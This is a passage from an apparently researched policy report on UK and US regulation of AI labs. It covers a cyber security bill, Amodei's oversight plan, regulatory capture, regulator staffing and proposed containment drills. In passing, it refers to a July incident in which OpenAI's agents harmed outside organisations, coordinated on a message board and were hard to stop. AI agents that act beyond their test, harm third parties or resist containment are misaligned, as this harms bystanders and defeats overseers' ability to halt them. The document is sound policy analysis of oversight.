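The powers sound much broader in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre used its model. This is similar to how a cloud company becomes a critical third party in finance, except that the customers would be many kinds of essential services.

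Smith's main complaint is that ministers introduced such wide powers late, with only one real chance for Parliament to examine them. MPs did get another chance in November, but the complaint is still fair, especially as much of the detail will come later. Smith also worries that companies will keep their best models out of Britain, which has no general-purpose developer of its own. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. This happened before the clause existed, so it shows that companies may hold models back from Britain, but not how much more the clause would make them do so.

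The bill was not yet law on 5 December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

The bill's general rules require faster reporting than any of the AI laws. A regulated organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning about a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. If these rules had applied to OpenAI and the deadlines had run from 20 July, the two reports would have been due on 21 and 23 July. The rules also cover significant security incidents that haven't disrupted a service, which matters because OpenAI's products stayed available throughout.

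Some technology providers would then have to identify and warn customers whom the incident had probably harmed. Even this duty might not have helped in July, because Hugging Face and the Australian agencies became victims of OpenAI's agents for reasons unrelated to being OpenAI's customers.

Peers have also debated personal liability for executives, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Such liability would bring the bill closer to banking rules. The secondary legislation would be the natural place to require a containment limit or a drill, but Narayan mentions neither in the statement. Narayan does promise government plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, which would help with incidents that a lab can't contain alone.

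### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the major companies calling for greater oversight. The most detailed recent plan from a lab's chief executive is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He opposes a general pause but proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

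The evaluators are the part of Amodei's measures most like bank supervision. US regulators station examiners at the largest banks, where they attend meetings and read internal reports all year. An evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May, or asked on 27 June what it would take for staff to stop the test. A lab could also spend part of the waiting period rehearsing how to contain the new model. The rehearsal is this report's suggestion, and Amodei's measures don't include a limit on containment time.

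Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A large lab can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can, and a government that blocks risky training runs might block the one the rival needs to catch up.

This is partly true, but it applies to some rules more than others. The revenue thresholds in the state laws exempt start-ups from most duties. A waiting period would set back the leading lab most, because it has the strongest model. A containment limit should, if anything, be easier for a small lab to meet, because it has fewer computers to search and fewer customers to cut off.

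Regulatory capture may be a bigger danger once supervision has started. Examiners who spend years talking privately to three or four companies can come to see things as those companies do, and some will hope to work for them. Bank self-assessments go to supervisors rather than to the public, so outsiders can't easily tell when a supervisor has become too lenient. Similar rules for labs could guard against this by making public each lab's containment limit and latest drill result, without details that would help an attacker.

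### Do regulators have the staff and access?

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the better-equipped public bodies in this field. According to Narayan's statement, it has more than 100 technical specialists, who are testing recent models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the government had spent the weeks before the statement working with the labs and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release, whereas bank supervisors don't have to negotiate for access to banks.

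MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry also point out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see a new model or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee's ten gaps in UK policy include the lack of legal powers to demand access to models and to halt deployment, and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. It also wants stronger controls on internal use, training and containment, which is where the July incident happened.

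The committee adds that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside the UK's reach. A British regulator could fine such a company or restrict its business in the UK, but it could not send staff to shut down the company's computers abroad.

Workload may be as hard a problem as legal power. The three outside researchers who examined the July incident would each have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day to cover everything themselves. A permanent supervisor would face this kind of workload at several labs at once, and would compete with those labs for staff.

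This is a reason to prefer rules that are easy to check. A supervisor has to understand a model to judge whether it is safe, and even the model's developers don't fully understand it. A surprise containment drill takes much less expertise, because the supervisor mainly has to record when the scripted agent first misbehaved and when it could no longer act. A small team could run one at each major lab every year.

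Existing regulators can also act without new laws. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests of AI agents. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes an ICO director as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely adds that these are only enquiries and that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. The ICO's interest is also limited to personal data, which would exclude a case where an agent took over a power station without touching anyone's records.

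### What a voluntary version could achieve

A lab could copy most of the banking structure now. Its board could approve a maximum containment time, and one executive could take responsibility for meeting it. Staff could write a self-assessment that includes the scenarios in which they expect to fail to meet that time. An outside body could then run an unannounced drill and publish the result.

This would be worth doing even without a regulator, because someone at the lab would have to decide, before the next incident, what staff must do about an alert like the one on 27 June. The named executive would also have a personal reason to find out whether the off switch works.

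Such a commitment is weak because the lab can drop it whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its published promise to run emergency exercises.

California's SB 53 could partly enforce such plans, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. If a large developer wrote a three-hour containment limit into its framework, that limit would become enforceable. The developer could still change the limit, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

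This also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to leave out a specific time limit. A lab that promises to contain a model within three hours risks a fine if it takes four, while a lab that promises to act "promptly" risks very little. California could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to state and explain a limit of its own choosing, as the PRA does with banks. A lab that chose too long a limit would at least have to defend it in public.

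Customers could apply some pressure before then. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that American supervisors are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the same regulators' public actions. A bank facing such questions has a good reason to ask a lab for its containment limit and latest drill results before signing a contract.

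A big enough group of banks could probably get those answers written into their contracts, but they would bargain to protect their own data and services. Hugging Face had no such contract with OpenAI, so a company in its position would still depend on the law or the lab's goodwill.
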